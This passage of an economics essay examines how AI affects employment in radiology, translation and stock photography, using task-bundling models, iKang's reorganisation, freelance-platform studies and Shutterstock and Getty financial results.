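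As Imas explains the model, a worker divides $h$ hours among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is $a$ times the hours spent on it. If a machine takes over $k$ tasks and does each at quality $\theta$ (theta), the worker spreads the same hours over the tasks that remain. Output before and after is

$$\left(\frac{a h}{n}\right)^{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{a h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

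Suppose a radiologist works nine hours, $a$ is 1, and there are three tasks: reading scans, advising doctors and overseeing scans. With three hours on each, output is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine reads the scans at quality 3, as the radiologist did, the radiologist has 4.5 hours for each of the other two tasks and output rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 61. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In this example, automation increases output as long as the machine reads scans more than about 44% as well as the radiologist did.

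Output for machines of different quality looks like this:

| Quality of the machine | Radiologist does everything | Machine reads scans | Machine does two tasks | Machine does all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 41 | 36 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 61 | 81 | 27 |
| 10 | 27 | 203 | 900 | 1,000 |

A machine of quality 2 is worth using for one task but not for two. A machine of quality 3 matches the radiologist's original work on every task, but output is three times as high if the radiologist stays and spends all nine hours on the last task. Replacing the radiologist gives more output only when the machine's quality exceeds 9, the quality a person achieves by working on one task all day. A hospital might replace the radiologist sooner than that to save the salary, which the table leaves out.

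The radiologist's remaining task is a *bottleneck task*, meaning that it limits how much the whole process can produce. Each improvement in the machine makes that task more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labor income, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when a job's output depends on its tasks multiplied together.

But the mechanism protects a job only until AI can do the last task. Imas points out that firms gain most from automating that task, because they can then stop paying the worker. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty, it still has to pay a worker to do the other nineteen, but if it spends the same amount to automate the only task left, it saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score much higher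 on exposure. One reader of the essay concluded, more gloomily, that such workers become more and more valuable and then lose their jobs all at once.

The model also assumes that people can turn spare time into better work. A radiologist who spends 50% longer on the phone with surgeons probably doesn't give advice that is 50% better. At the Latin American bank that launched an app, account managers had more time to sell mortgages but didn't sell more. Even if the remaining work improves, the number of radiologists still depends on how much more of it hospitals want.

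### Strong and weak bundles

Gans and Goldfarb assume that the same worker does all the tasks the machine leaves. A hospital could instead divide those tasks among different people. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centers on the cost of splitting up a job in this way. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do that task alone while a person does the other.

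In a *weak bundle*, a job's two tasks can be separated at low cost, so AI takes over one of them and the job narrows. Employment then falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a *strong bundle*, separating the tasks costs so much that the worker keeps both and AI only improves the work. This protects the worker's job and share of the revenue.

Several things can make tasks hard to separate. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk at Princeton, mentions tasks that have to happen in step with each other, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can measure only for the job as a whole. The Atlantic uses trial lawyers as an example of shared knowledge. A lawyer could have AI read the case law and draft the opening argument, but would then struggle to cross-examine a witness or answer the judge. A recruiter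 can let AI sort résumés and still interview candidates just as well, so those two tasks are only weakly bundled.

Radiologists have some of the same protection as trial lawyers. A surgeon who calls about a difficult case wants to talk to somebody who has studied the scan. Radiologists are also legally responsible for the diagnosis because they sign it, as Coy notes in *May Your Job Be Messy*. A hospital that let AI read the scan would still need a doctor willing to sign the diagnosis, and a careful doctor would want to look at the scan first.

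Bundled tasks can become easier to separate, though. Coy gives Garicano's example of a historian who studies only May 13, 1775. Nobody specializes that far, because coordinating with the experts on May 12 and May 14 would take more effort than the specialization saved. Coordinating with an AI takes much less effort, so firms may split jobs they used to keep whole. Garicano considers this a bigger threat to workers than automation itself. If AI takes the expert tasks and leaves only a "shell" of a job, pay falls, much as GPS made it harder for taxi drivers to earn what they used to.

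Once a job has survived automation, it is easy to call its bundle of tasks strong. Forecasting whether a job will survive would require measuring in advance how hard its tasks are to separate.

### Chains of steps

Separation also costs less when AI can do several neighboring tasks in a row. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call the smallest units of work *steps*. A worker can do a step by hand, or can have AI do it and check the result, trying again until it is right. If one attempt takes $t$ units of the worker's time and succeeds with probability $q$, the expected time is $t/q$. When AI does several consecutive steps, the worker checks only the last result, so the whole chain takes

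$$\frac{t_{\text{last}}}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_{\text{last}}}$$

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 by hand and give step 3 to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Giving AI all three steps takes only 15.6 units (4 ÷ 0.2565), because one short check replaces 31 units of work by hand. AI therefore does step 2, even though it fails at that step seven times in ten and the person is much faster at it.

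The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the two kinds alternate, it isn't worth using AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two steps AI does better come one after the other, it does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples all belong to one block of preparation, which AI could do in one go. A tutor does the same kinds of work between the student's questions.

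This helps explain why AI that looks for one condition at a time saves radiologists so little time. A person has to choose each tool and look at its answer before moving on to the next, so the automated steps never run one after another on their own.

The model also fits radiology less well because it assumes that checking the end of a chain takes the same time however many steps came before, and that the worker notices every failure. Those assumptions are reasonable for a program that either runs or crashes. But if AI reports that a scan is normal, a radiologist can check only by looking at the scan, which is most of the work that AI was supposed to save. Demirer and colleagues note that a longer chain could take longer to check, and that chaining would still be worthwhile if the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately, which may not be the case for reading scans.

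They tested the theory on job tasks from O\*NET, the occupational database that Frey and Osborne used, together with data on what people use Anthropic's AI models for. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the neighboring steps. AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it, but the results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These are correlations, and AI may do neighboring steps partly because they resemble each other. Comparing similar steps in different workflows reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

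In this model, as in Gans and Goldfarb's, small improvements in AI may change nothing until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then firms reorganize suddenly. The lack of disruption to radiologists' jobs over the past ten years is therefore weak evidence that the next five will be similar.

### A company that divided the job differently

iKang runs more than 150 health-check centers in China and reads about 8 million medical images a year. Gong, Li and Liu describe in a case study for the University of Hong Kong how it reorganized that work. (Jin Li is also one of the economists behind the theory of strong and weak bundles.) Each center used to have two or three radiologists, who read the scans taken there. The company had about 400 in total. Quality varied, because radiologists in smaller cities saw fewer difficult cases and had less experienced colleagues.

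iKang began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025. AI now reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then checks the marks, looks over the rest of the image and makes the final judgment. The company estimates that this halved reading time. Since radiologists no longer had to be where the scanner was, it moved most of the reading to 16 regional centers and reduced the number of radiologists to 160.

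Each radiologist now reads about 50,000 images a year, up from 20,000. Halving the reading time would by itself have cut the number of radiologists needed from 400 to 200. The other 40 jobs presumably went because the regional centers could spread work more evenly, and because iKang kept its better radiologists and paid them bonuses for extra reading.

According to the company, AI performed about as well as its most senior radiologists, and AI and radiologists together missed fewer problems than before. Customer complaints fell by about half, from a low level. All of these figures come from iKang, and there is no comparison group, but the fall in staff is too large to be a measurement error.

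The job at iKang was easy to divide because it was mostly reading. A general physician already combined the images with the patient's other results and wrote the final report, so radiologists had little contact with patients or surgeons. The same job title can cover a strong bundle at one employer and a weak one at another, and a radiologist in a hospital is safer from automation than one in a screening center.

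*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms choose where one job ends and the next begins. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so giving a highly paid worker simple tasks wastes money. But when tasks are split between people, each person has to work out what the previous one did. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface that anybody can use, and can widen a job when operating the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. AI can also change job boundaries without automating anything, if it makes work easier to pass from one person to another.

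In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this to a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could have one doctor both talk with other physicians and monitor the AI, or it could split these tasks between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. A skill that earned nothing extra before, such as spotting when a model has gone wrong, might then account for much of the pay, while skill at reading images might earn little.

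In Gans's model, keeping the tasks of a top job together can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Something similar happened at iKang, although the company chose whom to keep partly on error rates and reliability. The radiologists who stayed tended to be more experienced, and the company raised their basic pay. Garicano warns that this pattern also threatens training. Junior staff have traditionally done the dull work in exchange for learning the job, and employers have less reason to train them once AI does that work. American radiology shows no sign of this yet, as the number of training places is at a record high.

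### Law, insurance and demand for scans

American law is part of the reason radiologists have kept their jobs. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist. Makers of AI tools need new regulatory approval whenever they retrain a model. Insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that AI makes alone, because a faulty model could harm many more patients than a careless doctor could.

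These barriers also make it hard to find out what AI could do by itself. Hospitals that must keep a radiologist involved can't show how many radiologists they would need without that requirement. iKang's figures come closest to showing this, but a radiologist still looks over every scan there.

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Reading scans was an obvious target for AI, so if radiologists are doing well, he argues, people in other jobs can be more confident. West objects that a job the law reserves for people is a poor guide to jobs without that protection, and this seems the stronger argument.

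But the law doesn't set the number of radiologists. iKang still had a radiologist judge every scan, and kept some radiologists at local centers to comply with local rules, but it cut 240 jobs. Rules that require a person to sign each diagnosis keep the occupation from disappearing and slow the work down, but they still allow one radiologist to sign two and a half times as many diagnoses.

The number of jobs therefore depends heavily on demand for scans. Suppose that AI halved reading time in American hospitals, as it did at iKang, and that reading is a third of the job. Each radiologist would save a sixth of the working day, and hospitals would need 20% more imaging work to keep the same number employed. If AI did all of the reading, they would need 50% more. Growth of 20% seems well within reach in a field where the number of radiologists has grown 17% in a decade and vacancies still go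 unfilled. Growth of 50% would take much longer, but the time savings could come all at once.

iKang had no such growth to rely on. Most of its customers come through employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff, so the number of scans depends mainly on how many people those employers cover. Cheaper reading brought in few extra images, and the time it saved came out of jobs.

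## Translators: machine translation and the demand for human work

Unlike iKang's scans, translation is in much greater demand now that it is cheap. Google announced in April 2026 that people use its products to translate about a trillion words a month. A translator working at 2,500 words a day, five days a week, would finish about 650,000 a year, so translating Google's volume by hand would take more than 18 million people. The United States had 73,900 interpreters and translators in 2025, down from two years earlier. Most of the trillion words would never have gone to a translator, because nobody would have paid to have them translated.

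### What machines took over

US statistics count interpreters and translators as one occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, interpreters work with speech or sign language and translators with written text. Some people do both, but the skills differ. A translator reads the source text, looks up and records technical terms, writes a draft in the other language, adapts slang and cultural references, and revises the result, often several times. Self-employed translators also have to find clients and set prices. An interpreter must listen, understand and speak in quick succession, often in a courtroom or a hospital.

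Machines took over the written tasks in stages. Translation memory, which nearly all translators use, is a database of sentences that people have already translated. It saves translators from translating the same sentence twice, but cannot translate a new one. Programs that translate new text date to a 1954 experiment on an IBM computer, though research funding dwindled after a 1966 US report questioned whether the idea could work. *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* dates the field's revival to the late 20th century. Babel Fish, an early online service, appeared in 1997 and Google Translate in 2006.

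Early Google Translate worked out likely wordings from large collections of texts available in two languages. This was good enough to give readers the gist of a foreign web page, which few people had ever paid a translator for. In 2016 and 2017 Google switched to neural networks, and the drafts improved so much that correcting one, known as *post-editing*, could be quicker than translating from scratch. Language models such as ChatGPT also follow instructions about tone and terminology, so clients can now use them for some of the adapting as well as the drafting.

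Interpreting has changed less than written translation. It happens live, often between people in the same room, and most US states require court interpreters to be certified. But Google now offers live translation through headphones, so this difference may not last.

### The Google Translate study

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) tried to measure how many translators' jobs Google Translate had eliminated. (Frey also co-wrote the study behind the 47% estimate.) They studied 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Because the whole country got the app at once, they compared places where people used it more with places where people used it less, and measured use by how much interest each region showed in Google Translate online.

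Jobs for translators and interpreters grew more slowly where machine translation was used more. According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture about the research, each 1% increase in use was associated with employment growth about 0.7 percentage points lower. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

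The 28,000 figure estimates how many more translator jobs there would have been without the app, not how many people lost their jobs. Suppose a city had 100 translators in 2010 and would have had 150 by 2023 without the app. If it had 130 instead, the method counts 20 missing jobs, even though the city gained 30 translators. Michigan Public (2024) cites official figures showing that the occupation grew 49.4% nationally from 2008 to 2018, largely because of globalization. Adding the missing 28,000 to the official count of 78,300 for 2023 gives about 106,000, so the occupation ended up roughly a quarter smaller than it might have been. This is a rough comparison because the study used a census survey that counts workers differently.

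The causation behind this correlation could run the other way. If translators in a city are scarce, people there may use Google Translate because they can't find anyone to hire. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrument, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection to translators' jobs. Using only the differences in use that come from the instrument removes the effect of a local shortage. The relationship was still negative, and it held up in placebo tests, which repeat a calculation in cases where the supposed cause can't have had any effect.

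Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, quotes an objection from Gabriel Fairman, the founder of a translation software company, that searches for Google Translate don't reflect how the industry works. He has a point, since a company usually buys translation from an agency, which may run its own software, and the translator may live far away. But if searches are a noisy measure of use, the noise would normally make a real effect look smaller. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 28,000, but a weaker reason to doubt that the effect exists.

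The study also found that employers in places with high use of machine translation advertised fewer non-translator jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German than they otherwise would have. The slowdown was smaller in IT and engineering. Counts of translators leave out people such as bilingual receptionists who used to translate the occasional letter, so the total effect on paid translation is probably larger than 28,000 jobs.

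### Employment and pay since then

Growth slowed and has since turned into a small decline. Earlier official counts come from Slator, a news site for the language industry, and from Maryland ODHH, a state office for deaf and hard-of-hearing residents.

| Year | US interpreters and translators | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | Slator |
| 2023 | 78,300 | Slator |
| 2024 | 75,300 | Maryland ODHH |
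| 2025 | 73,900 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 75,400 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

In 2017 the government projected that the number of jobs would grow 18%, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. It now expects growth of 2% over the next ten years, compared with 3% for all occupations. Most of the roughly 6,000 openings it projects each year would replace people who retire or change occupation. The government changed its methods after 2018, so the 2016 figure isn't strictly comparable with later ones.

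Freelancers account for the whole decline in jobs since 2023. Self-employed people held 32% of the jobs in 2023 (about 25,100) and 28% in 2025 (about 20,700), while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. A client who wants less translation can send a freelancer less work without having to end a contract.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) gives a gloomier picture of the occupation. In its data, growth in the number of translators slowed to very little around 2010, when the official count was still rising quickly, and translators' share of all US employment has fallen by almost 20% from its peak. It also reports that translators' typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. In official figures, their median pay was $60,170 in 2025, 18% above the median for all workers. Both can be true because a small number of very high earners pull the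 economy-wide average well above the median.

Official figures also show a slight fall in real pay for interpreters and translators. Their median pay was 25% above the median for all workers in 2016. It has since risen 30%, while consumer prices have risen about 34%. These figures leave out the self-employed, who have probably done worse.

Surveys in other countries have had similar results. In Sweden, 36% of translators surveyed by the union DIK said that AI had made it harder to get work, and 46% said that it was pushing down pay (Colliander 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). A third had changed career or were thinking about it. Union members who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower.

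Reported employment is steadier in China. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"), quotes Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. By Peng's figures, about 6.87 million people work in translation in China, and the number is growing by 0.9% a year. The industry's output fell in 2025, but Peng notes that the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Employment could grow while measured output falls if buyers are moving their spending from translation agencies to software. More people sharing less revenue would also mean lower pay.

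### Post-editing

Translation agencies used to pay freelancers to write subtitles from scratch. Many now pay them to correct machine translations. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said that agencies in the field had cut rates per word by about half. To earn the same per hour, Čermoch would have to work about 3.3 times as fast, and the other translator about twice as fast.

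Post-editing doesn't save that much time if the translator does it properly. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the newspaper that it was two or three times harder than translating, because a translator has to study the original and the machine's version together. John Zimmerman, the founder of a project that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, analyzed 119 articles that took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed mistakes that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the mistakes changed the meaning. Translators still had to check the 73% of the text that needed no changes.

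The pay cut therefore reflects bargaining as well as productivity. A freelancer who uses AI privately and charges the old rate keeps the time it saves, at least until competitors do the same. When the agency runs the machine translation, it can cut the rate before it knows how long the checking takes. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames this way of organizing the work more than machine translation itself, and describes platforms that impose badly paid post-editing on translators while collecting their corrections to improve the software. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that treating the machine's text as nearly finished reduces the translator to "fixing" it and lets agencies present skilled work as a series of small, standard jobs.

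In Garicano and colleagues' terms, written translation is a weak bundle, because an agency can split drafting from checking by emailing a file. Drafting, the task that was automated, also required more expertise than checking, so translators are now in much the same position as taxi drivers after GPS. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse to do post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place.

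### Freelance platforms before and after new software

Freelancing websites record every job, so researchers can see changes there sooner than in national statistics. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studies Google's switch to neural networks for translation in 2016 and 2017. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a group that a new technology didn't affect from the change in a group that it did. Google switched language pairs at different times, so pairs still on the old system could serve as the comparison. The number of human translation jobs fell for the whole market and for individual translators. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* puts the fall at 13–20% for "analytic" translations, meaning ordinary ones.

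Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, made a similar comparison for ChatGPT. They tracked freelancers on a large platform monthly from May 2022 to October 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Translators got 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. Their earnings per job fell by about 23%, so most of the lost income came from smaller or cheaper jobs. Web developers on the same platform got more work and earned more.

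To explain the difference, Qiao and colleagues model freelancers who compete with each other while AI does two things. It reduces the demand for human work, and it reduces what the work costs a freelancer to produce. In the simplest model of this kind, each of $n$ identical freelancers does an amount of work

$$q = \frac{M - c}{n + 1}$$

where $M$ measures clients' demand for human work and $c$ is the freelancer's cost. Suppose $M$ is 100 and $c$ is 40, a gap of 60. An improvement in AI that cuts $c$ to 20 and $M$ to 90 widens the gap to 70, so freelancers do more work. If the next improvement cuts $c$ to 10 and $M$ to 60, the gap shrinks to 50 and they do less than they did at the start. Qiao and colleagues call the turning point between these two phases the inflection point. One reason to expect it is that costs can't fall below zero, so the gains to freelancers run out while demand for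 their work can keep falling.

They tested the idea on eleven more kinds of freelance work, treating the release of GPT-4 in 2023 as a second improvement. Some kinds of work gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained and then lost. As the model predicts, none lost and then gained. But two improvements within a few months are a weak test, and the model can't be used to predict when an occupation will reach its turning point.

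Experienced translators were more likely than less experienced ones to leave the platform, which fits what translators told the Financial Times about post-editing. They may also have had better options elsewhere, so leaving the platform doesn't mean leaving the occupation.

Later studies found similar declines. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes two of them:

- Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs.
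- Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell 21% compared with more manual work.

The Financial Times cites an index from the Oxford Internet Institute in which new translation projects on the main platforms fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes the effects of anything else that reduced online hiring in those years.

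Clients did some of this work themselves instead of giving it to another worker or to an agency's machine. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients used to post on Upwork, a large freelance site, and suggests that demand for freelancers may weaken most in activities that people readily do with ChatGPT. Bessen's definition of automation excludes self-service, but the translator loses the work either way.

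### Why more translation didn't mean more translators

In Bessen's formula, cheaper output keeps people employed if customers buy enough more of it. That works only if each extra unit still needs some human work. Let $V$ be the number of words that customers have translated in a year, $A$ the number that one person could translate from scratch, $m$ the share that no person touches, $e$ the share that people post-edit, and $r$ the time that post-editing takes compared with translating from scratch. The number of translators needed is

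$$L = \frac{V}{A}\,\bigl[(1 - m - e) + r\,e\bigr]$$

Peng's figures for Chinese companies give realistic values. Technology alone does nearly 30% of translation tasks, and post-editing accounts for about 40%. If post-editing takes half as long as translating, as agencies' rates imply, the bracket equals 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. Each word needs half as much human work as before, and the volume has to double to keep the same number of people employed. The table shows how quickly this requirement rises with the share that machines do alone, if the rest is split between post-editing and full translation as it is now:

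| Share with no human involved | Human work per word, compared with before | Growth in volume needed to keep all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 29% | 3.5 times |
| 90% | 7% | 14 times |

Volume has grown by far more than 14 times since 2006, but that may not be enough to sustain human work in the case shown in the last row, because the extra words are not a random sample. For example, a company might once have paid people to translate a million words a year of contracts and manuals. Now that translation is nearly free, it also translates nine million words of customer reviews and internal messages, which nobody checks. If people still translate half of the original million from scratch and post-edit the other half, at half the work per word, human work has fallen by a quarter although the company translates ten times as much.

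Cotton differed mainly in that every extra yard of cloth still needed some of a weaver's time, so higher sales could make up for the labor that the looms saved. If a machine does all the work of a translation, higher sales create no extra work for translators.

Translation went through a phase that resembled weaving. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that machine translation checked by a person cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that clients responded by having more translated. According to the Financial Times, more companies are now dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's version.

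US industry revenue fell by about 6% in real terms between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Frey describes the rise from $33.5 billion to $37 billion as growth, but consumer prices rose about 18% over those years. If demand for paid translation had been elastic, total spending should have risen as prices fell. Very little of the shortfall went to makers of translation software, which by the estimate Colliander cites sold only about $1.4 billion of machine translation in 2025, not counting general AI subscriptions.

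### Where people are still needed

Translators' best hope is that some text will always need a human translator, most obviously in law and medicine, and that the amount of such text will grow. Ariella Baltié, who translates legal documents into French, found two serious errors near the start of an AI translation. It called the plaintiff "the requester" and turned a woman's married name into a statement that she was getting married. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, saw an AI change the symbol for micro to milli, which would make a dose a thousand times too large. Bereuter thinks the danger is growing because AI translations now read so naturally that mistakes are harder to notice.

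These are individual cases, reported by people whose living depends on them, and human translators make mistakes too. François Yvon, a research director at France's national research center, doubts that systems built on probabilities can ever be fully reliable, but clients need only an error rate that is acceptable for the price. For a contract or a drug label, that rate is very low. Yvon expects the next step to be several AI models that check one another, which would reduce the errors that people are now paid to catch.

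Rules that require a certified translator or interpreter protect human work more firmly, since they apply even when the machine translation is accurate. But, as with radiologists, they don't stop one person from signing off on far more work than before.

Peng says that no reputable publisher would print a machine's translation unedited. Literary translators have long counted on that. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) says that many of them assumed style and emotion would keep AI out of their work, and expresses the fear that they will be replaced, as skilled mechanics were by the assembly line. A publisher could meet Peng's standard by paying an editor a post-editor's rate to correct a machine's draft of a novel.

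Some evidence of growing demand predates language models. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, used online job advertisements from 2015 to 2019 in ten countries to study demand for language professionals. Lightcast, which supplied the data, interpreted the results in a 2023 release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, as a sign that translators were using AI to get more done, since translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements. That interpretation was fair in 2019, but freelance platforms showed losses soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the official count has fallen every year since 2023.

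The case for continued demand for human work is strongest in interpreting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for sign language interpreters to rise as more deaf people make calls through video relay services, where an interpreter joins the conversation. It also expects continued military and security hiring. In China, 73% of buyers of language services want in-person interpreting, while 60% want written translation. American hospitals employed about 5,200 interpreters and translators in 2025, up from about 4,700 in 2023.

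The official count combines translators and interpreters, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in translation. If interpreters held half of the 73,900 jobs in 2025 and their number grew 15% by 2035, the number of translators could fall by about 11% and the total would still rise by the projected 2%.

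## Stock photography: when the finished product can be generated

When a machine drafts a translation, the translator can still earn something by checking it. A photographer who sells through a stock agency has no similar task left when a machine generates the picture, because the customer buys only the finished image.

Photographers and illustrators, known as contributors, upload their work to agencies such as Shutterstock and Getty Images' iStock. The agency adds each picture to a searchable catalog and sells licenses, either individually or by subscription. The contributor earns a royalty for each download, regardless of how long the picture took to make. A picture of an office handshake might sell thousands of times or never.

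Stock photographers do many tasks that a computer can't, such as hiring models, getting their written permission and setting up lights. But an image generator makes these tasks unnecessary, much as electric street lamps made the lamplighter's ladder unnecessary. The tasks form a strong bundle, but this doesn't protect the photographer's job, because a customer who generates the image replaces all of them at once.

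Switching also takes the customer little effort. Somebody who used to type a few words into an agency's search box and choose from the results can now do the same with an image generator.

Higher sales don't protect photographers the way they protected weavers, because selling another copy of an existing picture takes no work. Sales affect photographers only through their income and through whether new pictures are worth making.

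### Revenue from licensing and from training data

The two largest listed agencies, Shutterstock and Getty, publish results every quarter. Shutterstock reports image licensing as "Content" and includes sales of AI training data in a separate line called "Data, Distribution, and Services". Getty splits its licensing into "Creative", which is ordinary stock, and "Editorial", which covers news, sport and celebrities. It reports data licensing under "Other".

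In 2025 Shutterstock's Content revenue rose 4%, to $786.7 million. Shutterstock (2026) attributes the rise to a full year of sales from Envato, which the company bought in July 2024. Since late 2025 the year-on-year comparisons have included Envato in both periods, and they show a steepening decline. The figures below are changes from the same quarter a year earlier. They come from Shutterstock (2025) and its later releases, from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), which summarizes the company's latest filing, and, for Getty, from Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025) and Getty Images (2026).

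| Quarter | Shutterstock Content revenue | Shutterstock paid downloads | Shutterstock data and services revenue | Getty Creative revenue | Getty Editorial revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | −5% | −1% | – | +8.4% | −3.7% |
| Q4 2025 | −11% | −14% | −19% | +4.6% | +21.4% |
| Q1 2026 | −12% | −14% | −47% | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | −17% | −12% | −16% | −2.6% | +9.2% |
| Q3 2026 | −19% | −19% | −76% | – | – |

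Over the twelve months to September 2026, Shutterstock earned about $690 million from Content, 15% less than in the twelve months before. Selling training data didn't make up the difference, as the revenue line that includes it also fell by about 41%, from $210 million to roughly $124 million.

Data revenue varies from quarter to quarter with the timing of Shutterstock's deliveries, so the 76% fall in the latest quarter exaggerates the trend. But there is a reason to expect a lasting decline. CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), published by a trade association for picture agencies, asked how long AI companies would keep buying, since a company that has trained a model on a set of images doesn't need to buy them again. Some of the buyers also make image generators that compete with the agencies.

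Getty's figures are much less dramatic. Its Creative revenue fell 4.5% in 2024, grew in the second half of 2025, and fell again in the second quarter of 2026. One explanation is that Getty sells more to large organizations, which have been slower to use AI to make pictures. Another is that annual subscriptions make up 58.8% of Getty's revenue, so some customers who want fewer pictures may not cut their spending until they renew.

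The gap between the two companies also means that AI can't fully explain Shutterstock's decline. Adobe and Canva, which include stock images in their design software, have probably taken some of its customers. Shutterstock also paid $35 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into how it signed customers up and let them cancel. If it has since made canceling easier, that would reduce subscriptions too. Its subscriber count fell from 1,060,000 to 890,000 in the year to September 2026.

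### What customers would use instead

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock agreed to merge. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether their customers would still have enough alternatives, so it commissioned a survey. The survey, DJS Research's *Getty/Shutterstock Merger* (2026), covers 496 British customers who had recently bought or downloaded pictures from one of the two companies. They answered between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026.

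About 72% of the buyers surveyed said they would have bought from another paid supplier if theirs had been unavailable for their latest purchase, and 13% said they would have downloaded something free. Very few would have generated the picture with AI.

This offers photographers only limited reassurance, because the question was about a purchase for which the customer had already chosen stock over AI. The survey also left out people who had stopped buying stock pictures or had never started. These people matter a lot, because Shutterstock attributes its falling Content revenue mainly to difficulty winning new customers.

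Other answers show more substitution. About 52% of respondents had used AI to generate images or videos in the past year, and around half of those had mostly used the results instead of stock. This suggests that between a fifth and a quarter of all respondents were already replacing some stock content with AI. Most did so only occasionally. The most common answer was once or twice a month among Shutterstock's customers and once or twice in six months among Getty Images' customers.

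About 62% of the people who had generated images with AI thought the results were worse than stock, mainly because they looked unrealistic. People used generated images mostly for internal presentations and social media, while the most common use of paid stock was advertising. So AI seems to have taken over the least demanding uses first. Between half and two-thirds of customers, depending on the group, expected to use AI more over the next two years.

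Only about one in twenty of the customers contacted took part. DJS also surveyed equal numbers from four customer groups of different sizes, so the combined percentages describe the respondents better than they describe the two companies' customers as a whole.

The CMA put more weight on where the market was heading than on what customers had done so far. It concluded that AI companies without their own stock pictures were likely to compete increasingly with the two agencies, and that Adobe and Canva would probably become stronger rivals too. It therefore did not object to combining the stock businesses. This was a forecast, and Getty and Shutterstock had an interest in persuading the CMA that AI was a serious competitor, because that made the merger easier to approve.

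For editorial pictures, however, British news organizations had few other alternatives to Getty, so in May 2026 the CMA approved the merger on condition that Shutterstock sold its editorial business. Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, reports that Getty's board voted unanimously against the sale and that Shutterstock's shares fell 30% in after-hours trading. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) confirmed on July 7 that Getty had since formally ended the agreement.

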